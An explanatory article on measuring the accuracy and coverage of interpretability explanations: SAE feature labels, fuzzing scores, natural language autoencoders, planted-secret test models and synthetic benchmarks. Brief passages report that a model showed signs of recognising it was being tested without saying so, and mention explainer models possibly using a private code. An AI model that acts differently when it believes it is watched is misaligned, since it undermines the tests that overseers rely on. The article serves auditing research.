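# Validating an interpretability dashboard against ground truth: measuring the accuracy and coverage of explanations

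## What an interpretability dashboard shows and what could count as the right answer

An interpretability dashboard is an interface that shows explanations of what happens inside an AI model. Some dashboards attach short labels to parts of the model's internal state. Others draw circuit diagrams of how one internal part affects another, or describe in full sentences what the model represents at some point in a text. Validating a dashboard means measuring the accuracy of these explanations (the share that are correct under a stated test) and their coverage (the share of what should be explained that is explained correctly). Both measurements need ground truth, a correct answer obtained independently of the method under test, which nobody has for most of what happens inside a language model.

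### A feature page

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, lets visitors search more than 50 million internal components of openly available models. One page describes component 1681 at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The top of the page shows two labels for the component, "words related to the Star Wars franchise", written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "mentions of the 'Star Wars' franchise", written by GPT-4o mini. Further down, the page lists how the component directly affects the model's scores for possible next words. When active, it raises the scores for *Kenobi*, *Awakens*, *trilogy* and *Rebels*, and lowers the scores for fragments such as *onym*. The page also gives a density of 0.026%, meaning the component is active on about 26 of every 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words into which a model splits text).

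Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, *SAE Features*, describes the rest of the layout. A feature page shows the texts that activate the component most strongly, taken in this case from a sample of 24,576 web passages of 128 tokens each. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the component responds, and can vote on a label or submit a rival one. A language model also scores some labels out of 100. Johnny Lin once reported a score of 96 from GPT-4 on component 1681, apparently for an explanation Lin had submitted rather than either label now on the page.

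One common way of computing such a score is fuzzing. A judge model reads the label and then a series of excerpts with some tokens marked, and decides for each excerpt whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some excerpts the marked tokens really did activate the component, while in others the component was inactive and the marks are arbitrary. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page gives the formula:

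score = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

The true positive rate is the share of activating excerpts that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of non-activating excerpts that it rejects. A judge that guesses at random therefore averages 0.5, so a score of 60 out of 100 is only ten points above chance. The documented settings call for 100 excerpts of each kind, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a stored run for GPT-2 small with twenty activating excerpts and only five non-activating ones. If the judge accepts 18 of the twenty and rejects four of the five, the score is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85, or 85 out of 100. Changing one verdict among the five would move the score by ten points.

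Even on the Star Wars page, the right label is uncertain. The promoted words also include *Odyssey*, *Adventures*, *Theme* and the trademark sign, which fit film and game titles in general about as well as they fit Star Wars. Both labels could correctly describe the texts that activate the component but describe its effect on the output too narrowly.

Most readers of such pages are researchers. As Chen notes, those who train a new set of components often compare its label scores with those of older sets. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a suite of interpretability tools, with AI safety researchers in mind. AI companies also read similar explanations before they release a model, when more depends on the explanations being right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how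 Anthropic used sentences about a model's internal state in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. In one such case, the sentences repeatedly described the user's first language as Russian. This led the team to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. The same method also found signs that the model suspected it was being tested when it had not said so. Such a finding affects how far auditors can trust their other safety tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and a wrong explanation may lead them to discard good evidence.

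### From activations to labels

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 entries, so researchers can also treat it as a point in a 768-dimensional space. These lists contain whatever information the model has computed about the text by that layer, but the individual numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

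A feature is a property that the model represents internally. For example, a model answering a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream* might draw on concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*). Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. However, some properties may need more than one direction.

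Models seem to represent many more properties than they have dimensions, so the 768 entries of the list probably can't each stand for one feature that people could label. The superposition hypothesis explains how a model could do this. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these extra directions as long as few features are present at once, though a reading of one feature then picks up traces of others. Superposition also means that a single entry takes part in many unrelated features, so a label for that entry alone would be unclear.

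A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to undo this mixing. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is zero or a positive number that gives the strength of that direction in this activation. The dictionary entries are called latents, and component 1681 is one of them. It belongs to an SAE that Bloom trained on 300 million tokens of web text (*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, 2024). This SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation, and about 44 are active on an average token. The promoted words on the feature page come from multiplying the latent's direction *d* by the model's output matrix, which gives a number for every word in the vocabulary.

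Training an SAE minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ), which keeps most of the strengths at zero. Neither term depends on whether the model uses a given direction. A latent may therefore match a feature of the model, or it may only be a compact way to summarise activations. Bloom also had to choose λ and the size of the dictionary, and different choices can produce different latents for the same model.

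Bloom trained one SAE for each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, which gave nearly 295,000 latents for a very small model. That is too many for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels. A program runs the model over a large sample of text, records where each latent is active and selects the passages with the strongest activations. It then prompts a language model to describe what those passages have in common. *Circuit Insights* (2025) illustrates one format, which lists each token with its activation rescaled to between 0 and 10, so "the" might have a 2 and "most" a 10. A newer prompt, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, supplies 24 tokens around the point of highest activation and the words the latent most promotes. The labelling model is never given information about how the other model computes anything. It also tends to be given only the extreme cases, which Bloom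 warns "can be very misleading". For example, a latent might activate most strongly on Star Wars and more weakly on every other film series, but the strongest passages would not include the other series. A method called MaxAct\*, which *Circuit Insights* uses for comparison, makes the sample a little more varied by drawing 15 passages at random from the top 1,000.

### Explanations in sentences

SAE labels come from a fixed dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in free text, and it produced the sentences that Anthropic's auditors read. It consists of two language models. The first receives an activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both as copies of the model under study and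 first train them on summaries of ordinary text. They then use reinforcement learning to reduce the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*:

average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The idea is that a text good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of the activation's information. But the objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could satisfy it equally well with a private code, so the researchers add a penalty that helps keep the text close to normal language. NLAs also make false statements about the model's input text.

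An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the user takes activations from the model under study, inserts them at placeholder positions in a prompt, and adds a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, consisting of questions about the instructions the studied model had received, yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the activations. In each case the researchers knew the answer from the text or from an existing classification. A user who asks about a hidden goal relies on the oracle to generalise well beyond its training examples. What an oracle reveals also depends on what the user thinks to ask, whereas an NLA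 needs no question.

### The missing answer key

There is nowhere to look up whether the label on latent 1681 is right, because OpenAI's engineers never wrote a Star Wars feature into GPT-2 small. Whatever features the model has came about as training set its weights. The same is true of the much larger models that companies now sell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, "We lack ground truth for the information encoded in an activation in general."

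Latent 105306 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, one of Google DeepMind's open models, shows the problem well. Its Neuronpedia page carries three labels from three language models:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite offered a list: "Gibbs Free, bioaccumulation kinetics, Sweet Sixteen, Customer Reviews".
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet described instances of the symbol "%%", particularly in code or formatting.
- o4-mini described occurrences of the token "Gibbs".

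None of the three labels has a score. A majority vote would favour Gibbs, but the labellers worked from much the same kind of evidence and could easily have made the same mistake. The latent may respond to all of these things, or the labels may describe a few odd passages and miss what the model uses the direction for, if it uses it at all. A judge's score would help in part, because it measures how well a label predicts where the latent is active, but it would not show whether the latent matches a feature of the model.

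Researchers can get around this problem by planting the answer. They put a feature, rule, secret or circuit into the data or the model, run the explanation method without revealing what they planted, and compare the result with it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on twenty models, each trained to help the user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The word is absent from the prompt, so an explanation that names it must have drawn on something else, and anyone can check whether the explanation names the right word.

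Planting is possible at several levels, and for some statements the input text already supplies the answer.

| Source of ground truth | Where the right answer comes from | What it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | A researcher chooses the feature directions and generates activations by adding them together | Whether a method recovers the true features when the data follow those rules |
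| Networks with known computation | A researcher builds the network to carry out a chosen procedure | Whether an explanation describes the steps the network really performs |
| Models trained to follow a rule or keep a secret | A researcher chooses what the model learns | Whether an explanation reveals that particular rule or secret |
| Facts about the input text | Anyone can read the text | Whether a statement about the text is true |

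Synthetic activations come with a complete list of features, so a researcher can measure coverage as well as accuracy, but no language model is involved. Networks with known computation have been in use for some time, and Chen mentions work from 2023 that checked explanations on functions with known descriptions. A secret-keeping model is a real language model, but the researcher knows only the planted secret in advance, not how the model stores it or what its other features are.

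Facts about the text are the only source in the table that works on a production model without any preparation, but they are easy to misuse. In the Opus 4.6 audit, a check against the prompt would have found little support for the statement that the user was really a Russian speaker. That statement still led the auditors to the faulty training data, because it described what the model had inferred. A statement can also be true of the text but correspond to nothing in the activation.

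Some of the statements that auditors care about most fit none of the four rows. One example is the statement that a model believes it is being tested, since nobody can observe that belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed the circumstances, for instance by making test scenarios more realistic, and checked whether the NLA's explanations mentioned testing less often. This kind of check can show only whether the explanations change in the expected direction, not whether any single explanation is correct.

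## Turning "90 percent of explanations are faithful" into something that can be measured

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nobody could check this goal as stated. "Most" means a share of some list of model problems, but the goal doesn't include one. "Reliably" needs both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate, since a method that flagged every model would detect every problem. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Amodei also hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably catch a wide range of issues, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and bets that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Since 2027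 is much sooner than that, either the goal was more ambitious than the forecast or detecting "most model problems" is easier than building the brain scan.

A numerical target can be tested only if its terms are defined. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists targets of over 90% interpretable features and over 80% coverage. To use them, a tester would need to know who has to find a feature interpretable and what the 80% is a share of. According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but he guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If there were exactly a billion, and every feature found had a correct label, coverage would be 100% of the features found but about 3% of the concepts.

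Another 90% figure drew wide attention in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that produces a single number, and its two poles are the positive and negative values of that number. Cammarata classed another 7% of poles as having two related jobs and 2 to 4% as not yet understood. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review report.

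The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because Cammarata counted neurons that seem to do one thing, while Hilton was apparently talking about how much of a model's workings anyone can explain. A researcher could know what every neuron does and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata's 90% describes the neurons themselves and would be the same if nobody had labeled them, so it doesn't measure how often explanations are right.

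Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. In some small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons made sense when only strong activations counted. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change, but the two projects also counted different things.

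### Two goals on one roadmap

Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals that it hopes will act as a "forcing function" for work across the company. One goal, set in February 2026, covered alignment assessments of a model's behaviour and tendencies. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to give these assessments "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". According to *Previous goals* (2026), the roadmap's archive, the company had "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts of the goal and high confidence in the rest. Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October 2026.

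Unlike the percentages, this goal has a baseline, which is what testers could learn from behaviour alone. But it has no number and no test for what would count as meaningful. Anthropic's closing update reports that all recent system cards, the documents that describe the company's models and their safety tests, include evidence from interpretability. This shows that auditors use the methods, but not how much they would have missed without them.

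A red-teaming goal from the same month was easier to check because Anthropic reported what it counted, how many times and against whom. It wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) that would match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. In October it reported a comparison on eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons, which makes 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. However, the original goal asked only whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", Anthropic made that judgement itself, and the 24 pairs first appeared in the reported result.

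Whoever sets a target for explanations has to specify more in advance than someone setting a target for red-teaming. A tester can try a jailbreak and see whether it works, but there is no equivalent check for an explanation of an activation.

### What a definition has to fix

Before anyone can measure the percentage of explanations that are faithful, they have to settle eight things:

- **Unit:** a whole dashboard page, a label, a single claim, or a decision that someone makes with the dashboard's help.
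- **Population:** the models, layers, latents and texts from which the sample comes.
- **Weighting:** whether every unit counts equally, or whether those that are active more often, or affect the output more, count for more.
- **Object:** whether the explanation has to be true of the input text, of the activation, or of what the model goes on to compute.
- **Test and pass mark:** what a judge does with the explanation, and what result is good enough.
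- **Blanks:** whether a missing explanation counts as a failure or drops out of the calculation.
- **Baseline:** the score that someone could reach without looking inside the model.
- **Confidence:** how sure the tester must be that the true rate clears the target, given the size of the sample and the judge's own errors.

An invented example shows how much the first few choices can change the result. Suppose a dashboard covers an SAE with 1,000 latents. Of these, 600 have labels, and 540 of the labels pass a test. On a sample of text, the SAE produces 10,000 firings, where a firing is one latent being active on one token. The 540 latents with passing labels account for 4,000 of these firings.

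| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the labels are accurate? | 540 / 600 | 90% |
| What share of the latents have an accurate label? | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
| What share of the firings have an accurate label? | 4,000 / 10,000 | 40% |

The last figure is lower than the second because the other 460 latents are active more often, about 1.8 times as often on average. All three figures are correct, and a company could truthfully put any of them in a headline. The 90% matters most to a researcher looking up one labelled latent, while the 40% is closer to what an auditor needs to know when examining a particular conversation.

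The choice of unit matters just as much when explanations are longer than a label. If an explanation makes five independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Claims in one explanation probably aren't independent, since a method that misreads the topic of a text is likely to get several things wrong at once. Depending on how the errors cluster, the true figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever fall in the same explanation, to 90%, if they always come together. With independent claims, each would have to be about 97.9% likely to be true for 90% of the explanations to be right throughout. A circuit diagram with twenty labelled parts, each 90% likely to be right, would be right throughout only 12% of the time.

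When the unit is a decision, false alarms matter too. Suppose an auditor uses the dashboard to examine 200 models, ten of which have a serious problem, and flags nine of those ten and 19 of the other 190. The auditor has caught 90% of the problems and cleared 90% of the sound models, but only nine of the 28 flags (32%) are right. Decisions may be the unit that matters most to the companies now. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey says Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is investigating why a model misbehaved, and those investigations are judged by whether they reach the right conclusion.

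The population needs to be defined carefully even when everyone is studying the same model, because the share of neurons that matter depends on how they are counted. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that switched off all but the most strongly activated neurons. Keeping 7.8% of the neurons on each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9%. That count left out the shared expert, a part of the network that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included it and found that the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together gave 12% for the same rise in loss.

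The amount of work can also grow while a percentage falls or stays the same. In the Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rises roughly twentyfold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining 90% of them would leave about 1,400 unexplained in the smallest model and 28,600 in the largest.

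Baselines are easy to leave out, but they matter because an explanation can be correct without telling anyone anything new. Anthropic's roadmap gives a small example from outside interpretability. As part of a goal it later retired, the company ran an oversight process over a sample of its training data and found that the process "surfaced nothing beyond what our existing review processes were already catching". It stopped running the process routinely. Similarly, if a dashboard's explanations mostly repeat what is plain from the prompt, they might all be true and still add little to what an auditor could learn by reading the prompt.

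### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that NLP researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A program trained to imitate human justifications will tend to write plausible ones, but nothing in its training ties what it writes to the model's reasoning.

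The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used. Readers of NLA explanations could face a similar risk, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations read as plausible interpretations.

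Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject tests that use human-provided right answers, because these reflect what the model should do rather than what it does. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive because it mentions a popular actor. An explanation that cites the reviewer's praise for the plot would be false, even though it matches what a sensible person would look for.

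They add that nobody can obtain correct explanations to test against. Planted answers partly solve this problem. A researcher who trains a model to keep the word "moon" secret knows something about what the model does, rather than what it should do, so the objection to human-provided answers doesn't apply.

Another approach, which Barez proposes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, is to judge an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice when something is wrong. For example, a doctor might learn that a diagnostic model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the two often go together in that age group. If the doctor knows that the patient belongs to a group in which iron deficiency looks different, they can reject the diagnosis. Barez also wants explanations to be faithful, and counts one that makes users trust a wrong answer as a failure.

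Explanations can help users catch errors without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model. It actually highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. This system would do well on a test of whether experts catch errors. It should fail the other half of Barez's proposal, in which someone uses the explanation to find and repair the fault inside the model, because changing how the model handles punctuation would not fix the fault.

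Even among tests that don't rely on anyone's opinion, the percentage depends on what the explanation has to get right. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons and tested them in several ways. In one test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, with random text as the comparison, and was right 95% of the time. In another, the judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activity token by token, and these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. A description that gives the right topic may be enough for the first test. The second also requires knowing where and how strongly the neuron fires, and it measures the effect on the model's later computation. A team with a 90% target could therefore meet it or miss it depending on which test it chose.

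### Degrees of faithfulness and the need for a threshold

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They start with how researchers were testing it. Researchers commonly assumed that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. They also assumed that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. Researchers would look for a case where a method broke one of these rules, find one, and conclude that the method was not faithful.

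Jacovi and Goldberg expect this search to succeed against practically any method. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and leaves information out, so it will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. A standard that every method fails doesn't help in choosing between them, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by region of the input. A method might be good enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or trustworthy for one group of similar inputs but not for another. The aim is to be able to call a method "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

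A company deciding whether to release a model might object that a measure of degree is not enough, because it must either release the model or hold it back, and somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Definitions from public bodies don't set that threshold either. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats monitorability as the degree to which people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as it should. A regulator can measure that, but still has to choose how much is enough.

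This reply is right about decisions, but it does not refute most of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Their word "sufficiently" already implies a threshold, and they reject setting it at perfection. A yes-or-no verdict also works for a single claim, since the secret word either is "moon" or isn't. A method's degree of faithfulness can then be the share of such claims that are true.

Choosing the threshold is harder, and no single threshold suits every use, because mistakes do more harm in some uses than in others. A researcher browsing for ideas can use labels that are wrong a third of the time. An auditor who might discard a safety test because of an explanation that the model suspects it is being tested needs much higher accuracy. An overall figure can also hide poor accuracy on one kind of input. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations concern deception and only 15 of those are right. Overall accuracy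 can still be 90%, as long as 885 of the other 950 are right. A release decision that depends on deception needs a separate threshold for those 50 explanations.

### Reaching 90% without better explanations

A team under pressure to reach a target can do so more easily by hiding the hard cases than by improving its explanations. In the example of the 1,000 latents, suppose the team withdraws the 100 labels it trusts least, half of which are wrong. Of the remaining 500 labels, 490 pass. Accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, while the share of latents with an accurate label falls from 54% to 49%. Withdrawing doubtful labels is often sensible, since a blank is less likely to mislead a reader than a false label. But publishing the 98% without the 49% hides the fact that fewer latents now have an accurate label.

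Vaguer labels can also score well against random text. "Popular entertainment" fits every text that mentions Star Wars and few random web passages, so a judge using that label would separate the two almost as well as one using "Star Wars". This is a reason for caution about any score against random text, including the 95% from Tigges and colleagues. A tester can guard against vague labels by using harder comparisons, such as passages about other film series. If the latent is inactive on those passages, a judge using the vague label would wrongly accept them along with the Star Wars passages. Under the balanced formula that Neuronpedia uses for fuzzing, the score would be (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

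How a score for free-text explanations can be inflated depends on what is being counted. If the target is the share of claims that are true, adding safe claims raises the score. An explanation with four true claims out of five scores 80%, and adding five more like "the text is in English" raises that to nine out of ten, or 90%, without removing the false claim. If the target is the share of explanations that are wholly true, making fewer claims raises the score. Cutting each explanation from five independent claims to one, with each claim 90% likely to be true, raises the score from 59% to 90%. A tester can prevent both by deciding beforehand what the explanation must contain, but only if the tester already knows the answer.

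The team can also choose an easier population, such as a layer whose latents mostly respond to single words, or redefine what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata warns against directly optimising a single score like this, and included one partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number. The team loses most of these options if an outsider draws the sample before the team writes any explanations and the team has to publish accuracy and coverage together.

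### A target written out in full

Suppose a company wants to claim that 90% of its dashboard's explanations are faithful, and wants auditors to rely on that figure when they look for hidden behaviour. An outside team can test the claim by training copies of the company's model to follow secret rules, such as recommending one brand of car whenever a user mentions travel. The team has to confirm that each copy follows its rule, since training does not always work. A judge then uses the dashboard's explanation of each copy to pick the true rule from a list of similar ones. This penalises vague explanations, because "promotes certain products" would fit several rules on the list. Limiting each explanation to one sentence and one rule prevents padding.

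The result is much narrower than the original claim. It covers rules that somebody planted and leaves out whatever else the model learned in training. The figures of 300 copies, twenty rules and 20 percentage points are choices that another company might make differently, but anyone could carry out the test and find that the dashboard had failed:

> An outside team will train 300 copies of the model, each to follow one secret rule drawn at random from a list that the dashboard's operators have not seen, and will confirm that each copy follows its rule. For each copy, the operators will submit one sentence from the dashboard that describes a single rule. A judge who sees only that sentence will try to pick the true rule out of twenty similar ones. Every copy will count equally, and a blank will count as a failure. The whole 95% confidence interval for the success rate will lie above 90%, and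 the success rate will be at least 20 percentage points higher than that of a second group of operators who can only talk to the copies.

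## Testing feature recovery on synthetic activations

Each of the 300 copies in that test would contain one known rule among many features that nobody has listed. The test can measure how often a dashboard finds the rule, but not how much of the rest it describes correctly. Measuring that requires knowing every feature, as researchers do with synthetic activations. They train an SAE on the activations and compare its latents with the directions they planted. This method can't test labels, because the planted features have no meanings. But it can check whether the latents correspond to features at all, which every label on an SAE dashboard depends on.

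### Earlier tests with known features

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues introduced toy models, small networks for studying superposition in isolation. The same year, researchers at Conjecture trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic activations with planted features (*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*). They planted twice as many features as dimensions, making some more frequent than others and some likely to occur together. The SAEs recovered almost all of the features across a fairly wide range of sparsity penalties. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct activations well without finding the underlying features. That did happen when the penalty was too low, and they warned against judging recovery by reconstruction error.

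Other researchers looked for known features in small language models. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on the moves of Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and found that its activations contained the board position. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used Othello and chess models to test SAEs. The chess model had trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. The moves determine where the pieces are, so the researchers could compare the latents with the true board position. This test is more realistic than a synthetic one because training, rather than a researcher, determined how the model represents the board, but for the same reason nobody has a full list of what else the model represents.

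Most tests with planted directions have been small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) write in *SynthSAEBench* that toy experiments typically use fewer than ten features, and that studies of more complicated cases each built their own data, which prevented direct comparison of their results. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a small setup, planting 100 features in 50 dimensions with exactly five active at a time. SynthSAEBench plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, as many dimensions as GPT-2 small has.

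### Building the activations

The researchers first give each feature a direction by drawing 768 random numbers from a bell curve and scaling the list to length 1. They adjust the directions slightly to reduce the overlap between them, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With 21 features for every dimension, some overlap is unavoidable, and a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. If that neighbour is active with a strength of 5, a reading along the feature's own direction picks up 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, even when the feature is absent. This superposition part of the test shows whether an SAE can tell an active feature from traces of others.

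Next, the researchers set how often each feature fires. The probability falls with the square root of a feature's rank, from 40% for the most frequent to 0.05%, or one activation in 2,000, for the rarest. Concepts in natural text have a similarly uneven distribution. The researchers use the rare features to test whether an SAE learns directions that contribute little to its total error.

To choose which features fire in a particular activation, a program draws a number *g* from a standard bell curve for each feature. Feature *i*, with probability *p*ᵢ, fires if

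*g*ᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*ᵢ)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the bell curve below which a stated share of values lies. The threshold is about 0.25 for a feature that should fire 40% of the time and 3.29 for one that should fire 0.05% of the time. The numbers are not independent. Each is a mixture of 25 random factors that all the features share, plus some noise of its own, so features with similar mixtures tend to fire together. These correlations are weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction. They are there because an SAE can lower its error by merging features that often occur together into a single latent, a failure known as hedging.

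The program draws the strength of each firing feature from another bell curve, with a mean that ranges from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and replaces negative values with zero. Some features have more variable strengths than others. Weak firings are hard to distinguish from superposition noise, so this variation tests how well an SAE detects features that are only slightly active.

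The program then arranges some of the features into 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. Each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the trees contain 10,880 features in total, and the other 5,504 are outside any tree. A child can fire only when its parent does, and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time. For example, something can be a dog only if it is an animal, and it can't be both a poodle and a husky. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.

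These rules cancel many firings, so the researchers raise the children's probabilities in advance. If a child should fire in 5% of activations and its parent fires in 20%, the child must fire in 25% of the cases where its parent does (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05). The researchers also correct for firings that the child loses to its siblings.

The synthetic features include a hierarchy to test for feature absorption. Every poodle is a dog, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the "dog" direction in its poodle latent and leaving its dog latent off. The SAE still reconstructs the activation correctly, but the dog latent now has exceptions that no one would guess from its label. An auditor who relied on it to find every mention of a dog would miss the mentions of poodles.

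Finally, the program adds everything up:

*x* = *b* + *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a planted direction and each *c* is a strength, which is zero for features that don't fire. About 34 features fire on average. The researchers chose the settings so that the activations have about the same length as those at layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open model with 768 dimensions.

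The SAE trains only on 200 million of these activations, without access to the directions or the list of which features fired. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The recommended size is 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE this small can't cover every feature, but its latents can still be accurate or inaccurate for the features they match.

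### Scoring the latents

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the latents point in the right directions. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. The score is the average over the *m* pairs:

MCC = (|*w*₁·*d*₁| + |*w*₂·*d*₂| + … + |*w*ₘ·*d*ₘ|) / *m*

Each *w* is the direction of a latent, and *d* is the direction of the feature paired with it. Since both have length 1, their dot product is their cosine. Suppose three latents have cosines of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 with their features. The MCC is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.68, although one latent matches its feature almost exactly and another matches poorly. Anyone using the score to judge individual feature pages would therefore need the separate cosines too.

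One-to-one pairing prevents a latent from counting twice. An earlier measure, used by Conjecture, matched each feature to its most similar latent, so a latent halfway between two features could count towards both.

An MCC also has to be compared with the score expected by chance. A random direction in this space has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of the 16,384 features, so a dictionary of random directions would score nearly 0.15 rather than 0. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses a similar baseline to judge the similarity between SAEs from separate training runs. With limited compute, reconstruction could look finished while this similarity was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

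Uniqueness measures how much the latents duplicate each other. For each latent, the researchers find the feature with the most similar direction, then divide the number of different features found by the number of latents. If four latents have three different nearest features, uniqueness is 3 / 4 = 0.75.

A latent can point in the right direction and still fire at the wrong times. The researchers therefore also compare when each latent fires with when its nearest feature fires:

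- Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is active.
- Recall is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent is active.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

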